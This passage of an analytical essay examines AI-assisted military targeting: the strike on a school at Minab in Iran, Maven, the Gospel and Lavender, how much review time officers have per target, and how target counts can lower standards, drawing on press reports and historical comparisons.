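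It would be easier to judge the commanders if we knew how many of the targets had such a warning. If only a small share did, the commanders could have moved those targets to a later day and lost little. If nearly all did, the warning would have been almost no help in singling out Minab. A ten-year-old record matters little for a runway, for example, because the runway will not have moved. In that case, a commander could argue that rechecking every target would have sacrificed the surprise on which the first day depended.

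That argument is partly right, but it doesn't justify ignoring every alert. The staff could have rechecked the targets whose use was most likely to have changed, such as a two-storey building in a town. A reviewer who looked at a recent satellite image might have seen the pitch and the play markings. The senators also note that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so it was partly responsible for the shortage of time in the last days.

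### Old data, the software or the commanders?

Soon after the strike, much of the public debate was about whether Claude had selected the school. The historian Kevin Baker, in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, thinks this is the wrong question. In a later version of the essay, quoted by The Verge, he writes that "people failed to update a database", and that others built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal.

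The first half of his explanation is well supported, because militaries made the same kind of mistake long before they had Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the maps in use still showed it at its old address, although one map had the new address. Manson, who draws the comparison in The Verge, adds that someone had doubts and tried to call but couldn't reach the right person in time.

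The second half is harder to prove. The Belgrade case shows that a slower process can fail too. Staff who spent hours on the list for Iran would have been reading the same wrong entry. The work that shrank to minutes also included judging how targets fitted the operation's aims, which is a different task from checking whether the entry was true. The extra hours could have helped if someone had used them to open a recent image or ask who had last looked at the site. Manson thinks connected systems could make it easier to raise an alarm, but could also carry a bad entry to a strike more quickly.

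Officials cited by Bloomberg give more weight to the software, or at least to what people expected of it. They say some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If so, automation bias led these staff into an error of omission, in which they assumed the record was sound because they saw no alert.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contracts say. Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint can both be true, because software can work as intended while its users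 rely on it for something it doesn't do. Palantir has a commercial interest in limiting its responsibility in this way. But according to a person familiar with the matter, it has built a feature since the strike that looks for such inconsistencies, which suggests that the staff were wrong to rely on Maven for this in February.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources say that the platform for developing targets did warn that the intelligence was old, while Bloomberg's officials say that staff were relying on Maven to warn them. The accounts may describe different systems, in which case an alert in one might never have appeared in the other. Or they may describe different people, with commanders dismissing alerts that the staff below them didn't see. Linking the systems could fix part of the problem if the alerts never reached Maven, but it would achieve little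 if everyone could see them, because the people with the power to stop the strike would already have known.

The military says that commanders make the decisions, with help from AI. Nothing in the reporting on Minab contradicts this, and CNN's sources confirm it, saying that senior officers approved the strike. The military's position identifies who was responsible, but it doesn't show whether those officers weighed the evidence.

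The old database entry is the best-supported explanation, and without it the planners would have had no reason to list the school as a military site. Pressure to produce targets quickly is the next best supported, because CNN's and Bloomberg's sources both describe it. Overreliance on Maven is plausible, but the only public evidence for it is the officials' general description of what some staff expected.

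### The unpublished inquiry

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Pentagon analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. In a third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally have reviewed all the satellite images and other intelligence about the strike. By early July nobody had ordered it to, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent case. One of them said that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when news of the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the President's claims. A US official, however, told Cohen that the Pentagon intended a separate inquiry to replace the third stage.

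Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that inquiry in March and said a general from outside Central Command would lead it. Central Command received the findings in April. The US official said the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon still had not released the findings when their account appeared. Days earlier, a United Nations mission had found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. President Trump has told Fox News that he doesn't think there can be a conclusive report.

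Until the Pentagon publishes the findings, outsiders can't tell which commanders saw the warnings, what the warnings said about Minab, or what Maven displayed when staff opened the entry. Nobody has reported how long any reviewer spent reviewing the site. The claim that time pressure caused the strike therefore depends on what officials say about the planning as a whole. Maven's records might provide the missing details. Defenders of the system told Manson that every piece of data in it has a tag, so an investigator can trace what happened to it.

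### An overridden check and a 20-second check

In Gaza, B. checked a man's voice, but this could not show whether the man was a militant. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, the military's check did catch the relevant problem, outdated intelligence, and the warning reached people with the authority to stop the strike. The check failed because their decision didn't depend on the warning.

The approval was still a rubber stamp with respect to that fault, because the commanders approved a target with an outdated record just as they would have approved one with a current record. But automation bias can't explain their decision, because they went against the system's recommendation to look again. Their haste also differed from B.'s, since nobody has suggested that they had only 20 seconds. They had known about the campaign for weeks and chose to keep to its schedule.

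More review time would therefore have been useless to B. unless the army also gave him evidence to examine. At Minab, however, the satellite images and the analyst's 2019 note already existed, and even a short delay might have been enough for someone to look at them, provided that the commanders were willing to wait for the answer.

Investigators can also ask a commander who bypassed a warning to explain that choice, but an officer who followed B.'s procedure weighed nothing and can only cite the procedure. The Pentagon's investigators have interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike, but according to Cohen's sources, Central Command has allowed only a handful of officers to see what those service members said.

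## How many targets do the systems produce, and how much time does that leave for each?

B. is one of the few reviewers to have said how long he spent on each target. Nobody has reported a comparable figure for the American officers who prepared the strikes on Iran. The average time per target can be calculated from the number of targets that need checking and the number of people who check them. Armed forces and software companies often publish target figures, but they don't say how many people check the targets.

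### What the published numbers count

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets in a day, officers approve 600 of them and aircraft strike 300. A spokesman could truthfully give any of these figures as the day's number of "targets". Review time depends on the number nominated, because reviewers also spend time on the targets they reject. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) notes that one target may take several strikes and one strike several bombs. In the first days of the war, Israel reported 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs, while the United States mostly counted targets.

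The best-known Israeli figures come from Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until 2023. In an interview that year, Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but produced 100 new ones a day during the fighting of May 2021. He credits the army's Targeting Directorate, which had hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as AI. He doesn't name the Gospel, the program that proposes buildings and other sites, though writers often quote the 100 a day as its output.

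An increase from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is 730-fold. Kochavi described a much smaller increase at a military intelligence conference. According to JNS, he said the army now produced a year's worth of targets in a month or two, which is six to twelve times the earlier rate. Both claims could be true if 100 a day was a wartime burst in one small territory, but then that figure would be a poor guide to the directorate's normal output.

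Kochavi also said that the army attacked half of the 100 targets. He didn't explain what happened to the others. Reviewers may have rejected them, or the air force may not have attacked them yet, so the figure doesn't show how often reviewers rejected targets.

In the war that began in October 2023, the directorate produced some 150 targets a day, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. The article's headline gives 12,000 as the number of targets identified, while its text gives it as the number struck. The army announced on 1 November that it had struck 11,000 targets, which Airwars calculates as about 478 a day over 23 days. At 150 a day, the directorate would have added fewer than 3,500 in that time. If both figures are right, most of the targets struck came from the existing target bank or from other units. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* cites the wide use of the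 Gospel as one reason for the large number of targets, but doesn't establish how many the program itself nominated.

Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media. These figures describe the system's capacity, not how many targets officers looked at or approved. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles American satellite imagery, told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again, as CSIS reports. The fivefold increase matches the rise from 1,000 to 5,000, so both claims may come from the same estimate.

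The comparison between 20 soldiers and the 2,000 staff of 2003 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which is based on interviews and a visit to one of the exercises. Probasco doesn't give a number of targets with the comparison. The soldiers practised telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, first in simulations and finally with live fire at practice targets.

### Strikes in Iran

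The public figures for Iran count targets struck. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The Jerusalem Post (2026), which followed updates from Central Command (CENTCOM), gives 900 for that period, 300 for the second day and 500 for the third. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the total had passed 13,000 after 38 days (Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*). The average therefore fell from about 460 a day in the first 13 days to about 220 in the last nine.

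Maven generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Military Times. Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that the first day's thousand was "not exclusively down to AI".

Even the busiest day's total was far below 5,000. CSIS attributes the slower pace after the tenth day partly to aircraft maintenance and crew rest. It also thinks the original list was running out, and that new targets took time because staff had to identify and validate them and plan the attacks. If Maven had been producing 5,000 usable targets a day, the planners would hardly have run short of them. This suggests that the software's speed was no longer the limit, and it is modest evidence that people were still doing some validation.

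### Dividing the hours

The average review time is

t = R × H / N,

where R is the number of reviewers, H is the hours each of them works and N is the number of nominations. Suppose that 20 reviewers, as many as in the exercise cell, work 12 hours a day. Together they have 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes.

| Nominations a day | Minutes for each | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | Kochavi's figure for May 2021 |
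| 500 | 28.8 | Upper end of the later strike rate in Iran |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | Maven's capacity before language models |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | Maven's capacity with language models |

The 20 reviewers and the 12 hours are assumptions, because nobody has published how many people review Maven's nominations, how long they work or how many nominations reach them. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, but most of them may never review a target. If 1,000 of them did so for 12 hours a day, they would have 144 minutes for each of 5,000 nominations. The table therefore shows that American officers would have had three minutes per target if a cell of 20 had received everything Maven could process, but not how long they actually had.

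The 500 in the table is also lower than the real number of nominations, because it leaves out those that the staff rejected or never struck. The formula allows no time for breaks, meetings or second opinions. If two people have to read each nomination, each reader gets half the time.

An average is also a poor guide to the first day in Iran. Central Command was working from a long-standing list, so its staff could have checked the targets beforehand. Twenty people with four weeks to review 1,000 targets would have had almost seven hours for each. A large opening strike can be carefully reviewed if someone rechecks old entries in the weeks before it, which did not happen with the school at Minab.

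For dynamic targets, the target's movements can limit review time more than the number of reviewers does. Caine counted 4,000 of these targets, or about 105 a day. The assumed 20 reviewers could give each one more than two hours of work, but a missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes. Adding reviewers does little to help in that case.

Some of the system's supporters have given figures that can be used to estimate how much time they expect each target to get. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an interview quoted by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Assuming everyone worked 12 hours a day, each target took about five minutes of staff time, compared with more than 100 hours in 2003. Sankar was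 promoting his company's product, and he was talking about planning as a whole. Probasco reports that army leaders hope units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. She doesn't say how many people would share the work, but if it were 20, each decision would get 72 seconds.

The best reply to these calculations is that analysts may get more done in a minute with Maven than without it. If Cukor was right that analysts used to spend only 3 percent of their time on analysis, and if Maven did all the gathering for them, they could do as much analysis in 14.4 minutes as they used to do in eight hours. Even 2.9 minutes would match more than an hour and a half of the old work. But the 3 percent was an offhand estimate. Gathering evidence is also partly a way of checking that evidence, because an analyst who has to look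 for a recent photograph of a warehouse finds out whether one exists.

### When nominations outrun the reviewers

Suppose a force spends at least ten minutes on every nomination. The same 20 people can clear at most 1,440 a day. They finish early if 1,000 arrive, but if 5,000 arrive each day, 3,560 remain at the end of the first day and almost 25,000 after a week. Clearing that backlog would take about 17 more days, even if the software proposed nothing more. By then some of the evidence would be out of date, and those nominations would need checking again.

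The simplest way to clear the backlog is to spend less time on each nomination, which brings the average back to 2.9 minutes. Reviewers who see the queue growing may do this without being ordered to.

The force could also increase the number of reviewers from 20 to 70, which isn't many for a large army. But part of the appeal of such software is that it reduces the need for staff. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* argues that commanders would probably want several human sources to cross-check the Gospel's proposals. This would occupy many of the Targeting Directorate's analysts and cancel some of the gain in efficiency.

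Another solution is to approve nominations in groups. One decision can reasonably cover 30 fighter aircraft on a military airfield, because checking the airfield covers most of what matters about all of them. It fails for 30 men who share a score of 80, because each has his own job, relatives and phone. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, which meant approving people in groups.

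Finally, the force could strike fewer targets and let the remaining nominations lapse. Some real military targets would then survive, which a commander may find hard to accept. Someone must also choose which 1,440 nominations the reviewers see. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Maven can rank target lists by strategic importance, so the force could easily leave that choice to the software. That would be acceptable if the ranking were good, but a target can rank high in importance even when the evidence for it is weak.

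The time available to check each target depends heavily on staffing. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. Reviewing them all at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which the 20 reviewers could finish in one 12-hour day. At 30 minutes each it takes 18,500 hours, or 77 such days for the same 20 people. But the Targeting Directorate alone had hundreds of staff, and 300 people working 12 hours a day on nothing else could have given every name half an hour in just over five days. They had other work, and half an hour may be too little to establish who a man is. Still, the army was short of time partly because of how many people it assigned to the task and how soon it wanted to strike.

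### From minutes to mistakes

Review time matters because of the errors that reviewers miss. The expected number of wrong approvals is

N × (1 − p) × (1 − d),

where N is again the number of nominations, p is the share of them that are right and d is the catch rate. N × (1 − p) gives the number of wrong nominations, and the reviewers let through the share 1 − d.

Suppose that 90 percent of nominations are right and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong and 50 of those are approved. If the number of nominations rises to 5,000 and the hurried reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, 400 of the 500 wrong nominations are approved. Nominations have risen fivefold and wrong approvals eightfold. If reviewers had still caught half of the errors, 250 would have been approved, so weaker checking accounts for the other 150.

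Both catch rates are invented, and experiments would have to show whether haste lowers them this much. The 90 percent matches the reported result of the Israeli army's sample check of Lavender, but that check covered only whether people were affiliated with Hamas. Nobody has published p or d for Maven or the Gospel.

The formula counts approvals, and a force may not have the aircraft to strike everything it approves. Suppose it can hit 500 targets a day, picks them at random from the approved list, and has reviewers who never reject a sound nomination. In the first example, 50 of 950 approvals are wrong, so about 26 of the 500 strikes are too. In the second, 400 of 4,900 approvals are wrong, which gives about 41 wrong strikes. Wrong approvals rise eightfold, but wrong strikes rise by only roughly half, and all of that rise comes from the lower catch rate. The number of nominations is most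 dangerous when a force can strike nearly everything on its list, or when it makes reviewers hurry.

Better software could offset the weaker checking, which is a serious argument for investing in accuracy. If 98 percent of 5,000 nominations were right and reviewers caught half of the errors, a force would be back to 50 wrong approvals. But the extra nominations often come from a lower threshold, which makes them less reliable. If 90 percent of the first 1,000 are right but only 80 percent of the next 4,000, then 900 are wrong, and reviewers who catch a fifth of those approve the other 720.

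### Why Maven's 60 percent isn't p

Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, according to Pentagon data published in 2024. This figure is not the share of nominations that were correct (p), so it does not imply that 400 of every 1,000 nominations were wrong.

Suppose there are 100 tanks in a valley, and the software marks 60 of them and nothing else. It has identified 60 percent of the tanks, yet everything it marked is a tank. The 40 it missed lower its recognition score but never become nominations.

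A highly accurate program can produce mostly false alarms when the objects it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a district has 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers, and the software correctly labels 95 percent of the launchers and 95 percent of the other vehicles. It marks 95 of the launchers, but it also marks 5 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 marked vehicles, or about 16 percent, are launchers.

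Several steps also separate a label from a nomination. Analysts can correct or discard the label, which should raise the share of nominations that are right. But a nomination can be wrong even when the label is right, for example if a program correctly recognises a truck and the nomination calls it military when it is carrying flour. Some nominations, such as that of the school at Minab, don't seem to come from image recognition at all.

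The 60 percent figure is also old. Manson told Democracy Now! that early versions of the software had trouble with objects as small as three pixels, and that the algorithms improved, particularly while the United States was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no new accuracy figure. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system had performed in Iran.

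A program's own confidence score can't replace p either. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions in 2021 while reporting 90 percent confidence. Measuring p requires taking a random sample of nominations and checking what each person or building really was, using evidence that the software didn't supply.

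## What happens when the number of targets becomes a goal?

The time available for each target depends partly on how many targets a force decides to look for. The Israeli army decided to look for many more after its air force ran out of targets.

### Running out of targets

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the Israeli air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day in two wars in Gaza, and that it had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

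The army founded its Targeting Directorate in 2019 to end these shortages. According to RUSI, its staff were supposed to fill a target bank before a war began. This aim is sensible because an analyst can spend weeks checking a file in peacetime, and an air force with a full bank doesn't have to improvise one during the fighting.

But the air force ran out of targets again in 2021, two years after the directorate opened, even though Kochavi says the directorate was then producing 100 new targets a day. Israel attacked 1,500 targets in 11 days, or about 136 a day, so aircraft were probably still attacking targets faster than the staff could add them. In 2023 the officer in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them.

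A shortage of targets may mean that analysts don't know enough about the enemy and need to do more intelligence work. It may also mean that the air force has already destroyed most of what it usefully can, which would give commanders a reason to ask whether to keep bombing. A directorate that exists to prevent shortages will tend to assume that the cause is a lack of intelligence.

### Pressure for more

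The army used up targets much faster in the war that began in October 2023. It said it attacked 15,000 in the first 35 days, almost 430 a day. According to a Washington Post passage quoted by Slashdot, the target bank ran low and the army turned to the Gospel to keep up the pace.

One officer who worked in the Targeting Directorate told +972 Magazine that they followed a checklist and had no time to look deeply into a target, because "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The Conversation's *Gaza war* quotes another officer, from the Lavender investigation, who said that superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets. Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign* recounts that the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had written about a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Someone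 who thinks of approval as a bottleneck will want to make it faster, and the easiest way to do that is to check less.

Most of these accounts are anonymous, and nobody has published a written quota or the standards the army uses to assess its targeting staff. RUSI also doubts that the Gospel is as capable as the reports suggest. It thinks that software more likely finds patterns in the data while people create the targets, and adds that military lawyers must approve every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. If people do create the targets, analysts would have felt the pressure for numbers even more directly.

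The decision to treat junior militants as human targets also made far more homes available for attack. A security official told +972 Magazine that in earlier operations, staff could get approval for a strike expected to kill up to five civilians in a house only if a senior commander lived there. Another source said that under a general order of "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. A single order could therefore allow strikes on many targets at once, although nobody had learned anything new about the people in the files.

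Software made this practical. The sources said most senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when a war starts, but the Gospel can find the homes of large numbers of junior members.

The widening had other causes besides the number of targets. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as tower blocks and public buildings. A source from earlier offensives said superiors asked staff to look for towers in which they could attribute half a floor to Hamas. Sources said such strikes were meant to put pressure on civilians, though the air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that every one had a legitimate military target. An army that wants to destroy Hamas would probably also have attacked more junior members even without a shortage of targets. The best evidence that the count itself mattered comes from the officer who added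 names to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen.

### How a count lowers the standard

A headquarters can easily report how many targets its staff nominated and its aircraft struck each day. It may need months to find out how much those strikes weakened the enemy, and it may never learn who died in them. The number of targets is therefore the figure most likely to appear in the evening briefing.

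A commander who hears the number of targets every day will start to compare it with the day before and treat a rise as progress. Units that report high numbers look effective. The number can become a goal without anyone ordering a quota.

An army usually strikes its best-documented targets first, and those it destroys come off the list. To keep the number of targets steady, the staff must either find new ones of the same quality, which takes time, or accept weaker ones. They can lower the score at which someone becomes a target, ask for one source instead of two, allow more civilian deaths or include junior members as well as commanders. According to the people who spoke to Abraham and Dwoskin, the Israeli army did all of these things after October 2023, though not necessarily to keep the number steady.

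Rejections then start to look like lost output. Suppose two analysts each receive 50 nominations in a shift. One approves all 50, while the other examines them more closely, rejects 15 and approves 35. She appears to be 30 percent less productive. The daily figures don't include a flour warehouse and two families that her rejections may have spared. They don't include her colleague's mistakes either, unless someone checks who died in the strikes, and Abraham's sources said the army stopped making these checks for junior militants. A supervisor who sees only these figures will reasonably conclude that she should work faster.

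Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes unreliable once an organisation rewards people for raising it. Counting targets is not always harmful. In the first days of a war against a conventional army, for example, the staff may have more airfields and warships to choose from than the aircraft can strike, so the daily number can rise without any fall in quality. The danger is greatest when good targets are scarce and commanders still expect the number to hold steady or grow.

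### Vietnam, the drone war and Kosovo

American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy dead. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023), an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, links this practice to Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive who relied heavily on numbers as secretary of defense. His officials assumed that more enemy deaths would bring victory closer, so troops were under pressure to kill as many suspected enemies as possible. Troops often identified suspects by signs as crude as clothing. Wayne Smith, an American medic, called the result "a real incentivizing of death".

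Senior officers distrusted the count as well. Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam for his book *The War Managers* (1977). Only 2 percent of them thought the body count was a valid measure of progress, and 61 percent said units often inflated it.

The inflation of body counts makes Vietnam a less exact parallel. A unit could raise its count by inventing deaths, which harmed no one, just as an analyst can fill a target bank with poor nominations that no aircraft ever attacks. Both practices show that people adjust their work to the number, but nobody is killed unless someone also acts on the weaker standard, as Smith's account suggests some troops did.

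A target list can grow simply because striking has become easy. In the American drone war, standards seem to have fallen without any known quota. The first targets were supposed to be confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but Renic and Schwarz argue that this standard deteriorated as the killing became routine. They quote Barack Obama's remark that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". Obama said he had to impose reforms to remind everyone involved that it wasn't target practice.

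In the 1999 war over Kosovo, General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, reportedly wanted a list of 2,000 targets. The CIA, which didn't normally choose bombing targets, nominated a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency in Belgrade. The bombs hit the Chinese embassy instead and killed three people. That July, CIA director George Tenet told a House committee that the procurement agency was the only target the CIA had nominated in the campaign. He said CIA officers had located the building by a method unsuited to aiming bombs.

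Kosovo is weaker evidence than Vietnam that counting lowers standards. The search for targets may explain why the CIA nominated one at all, but not why the officers got the location wrong, which they could have done with a list of 20. NATO governments could also still reject targets, and some did, so a numerical goal doesn't by itself take away the power to refuse.

### Denying medical claims in bulk

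Journalists have obtained better records of hurried approvals from the American health insurer Cigna than from any army. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica described a program that compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for a given diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, it went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

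Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for routine tests and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. This defence is partly fair. If a doctor has carefully approved a rule for a simple test, the company may be able to apply it to thousands of similar claims. But the judgment is then made when the doctor approves the rule, and it's hard to see what a doctor adds by spending 1.2 seconds signing off on each claim.

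Those records show how fast the doctors worked but not why. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who worked on other kinds of cases, told ProPublica in an account published in 2024 that managers tracked how many cases each doctor handled and threatened to fire her for being too slow. Cigna replied that it expects thorough, independent reviews and doesn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp denials. Day is one witness in a dispute with a former employer, but she describes the same position as that of the analyst who rejects 15 nominations out of 50.

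Targeting staff may hear about very few of their mistakes, unlike insurers, who hear about at least some of theirs because patients can appeal against denials.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia offers the best available comparison for judging whether software that helps a force find and strike more targets also harms more civilians. Maven's image recognition reached an American base there in December 2017, according to Manson's book, as cited by Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The Intercept published the same investigation, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures. Deaths per strike are calculated from these figures.

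| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher rate. A larger share of strikes harmed civilians, and those that did killed between two and three people on average in both periods.

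The higher rate could be chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. The number of strikes rose too much to be chance, but military policy also changed. In March 2017 President Trump signed a directive that declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and gave commanders more freedom to strike, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. Until then they had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without Maven.

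The directive came about eight months before Maven did. The "before" period therefore includes some 16 months under the stricter rules and eight under the looser ones, so comparing the two periods can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the software. That would require comparing strikes with and without AI under the same rules, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson even claimed there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific strikes. But Maven's defenders told Manson that every piece of data in the system has a tag, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's claim.

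Other evidence suggests that the rules mattered a great deal. In 2019 Amnesty International blamed looser rules of engagement for mistaken attacks in Somalia, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (2019), though the US command for Africa rejected all of Amnesty's findings. In 2025 American forces carried out 124 strikes there, nearly twice the previous annual record, after the Pentagon stopped requiring White House approval for strikes outside formal war zones. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman for the command said the increase corresponded directly with this change. Maven had arrived in Somalia seven years earlier, so its introduction can't explain the rise.

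The counts are also uncertain. An older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 as its lowest estimate of civilians killed in declared or likely American actions since 2007, fewer than the 104 deaths in the four years that Shabibi compares. The difference may be because he counts alleged strikes, a wider category.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Pentagon could test that claim by releasing records of which strikes used the technology.

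Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is known. In 2019, while American special forces were raiding the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor, Barakat, said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. If the vehicle had been carrying gunmen, the same detection might have saved American soldiers. The software gave the commander one more possible target, but he couldn't learn from the detection who was in the vehicle.

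### Does the system make killing routine?

Renic and Schwarz argue that such systems do more than create bad incentives. They write that some of the worst violence in history was orderly and unemotional, and they worry about "intensified systematization", in which calculating, classifying and optimising for killing become more important than anything else. The people targeted then become members of a category, and individual differences that might show that someone isn't a legitimate target are overlooked.

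The process also changes the people who do the killing. Renic and Schwarz draw here on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described how moral restraints against violence weaken. When someone in authority approves the killing, the people who carry it out no longer feel that they are choosing it. Dividing the job into small, repeated tasks leaves them few moments when a moral question could come up. They also stop seeing the victims as people. Renic and Schwarz think that autonomous weapons intensify all of this, partly because users rarely understand the machine's calculations fully and so defer to it as an authority.

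They stress that they aren't equating such weapons with genocide. In her piece for The Conversation, Schwarz extends the argument to decision-support systems such as Lavender, whose speed, she writes, creates a sense of urgency that favours action over inaction. She cites Manson's report that an operator using Maven could sign off 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, instead of 30 an hour. She also argues that categories such as "collateral damage", which should restrain violence, can enable more of it. One example is the order "Collateral Damage 5", which, according to +972 Magazine's source, authorised every strike below its limit on civilian deaths. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) goes further and argues that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from militaries that depend on AI.

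The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that autonomous weapons don't decide anything and only carry out the targeting rules people give them. Schwarz and Renic answered his wider critique in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). Another objection is that human soldiers often kill civilians out of anger or revenge. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that machines have no such emotions and argues that they are often more precise as well. B. defended Lavender in much the same way. Renic and Schwarz accept that people are an unreliable safeguard, but reply that taking emotion out of war does nothing to prevent cold, methodical killing.

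Renic and Schwarz's account fits B.'s work well, because superiors had given permission, the task was short and repeated, and a machine supplied the list of names. But the account is hard to test, because careful targeting is also systematic. Routines such as no-strike lists and mandatory legal reviews protect people, and Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that systems can restrain violence as well as spread it. A targeting system's effect depends largely on what its users are trying to maximise.

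The best practical reply to their argument is that a longer and better-described list lets commanders choose less harmful targets. Suppose a commander wants to cut off an enemy brigade's communications, and destroying any one of three relay stations would do it. His staff expect a strike on the first to kill 20 civilians, the second six and the third none. If they have found only the first station, he must accept 20 deaths or leave the brigade in contact with its headquarters. If they have found all three, he can choose the third and kill no civilians. But a commander who wants a high number of targets will strike all three, and 26 civilians will die.

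The Israeli military says it uses the Gospel in the first way. It claims that the system reduces civilian casualties, while critics call it unproven at best, according to WYSU (2023). The public figures give the military's claim little support. By about 10 November 2023 the army had attacked 15,000 targets, and 11,078 Palestinians had been killed according to United Nations data, or about 0.74 per target. In 2014 the army struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets, and a UN commission of inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinian dead, or roughly 0.4 per target. These ratios are crude because the dead include fighters and people who died in ground combat. Even so, the ratio nearly doubled, when one would expect it to fall if the army had used its longer list mainly to pick less harmful targets.

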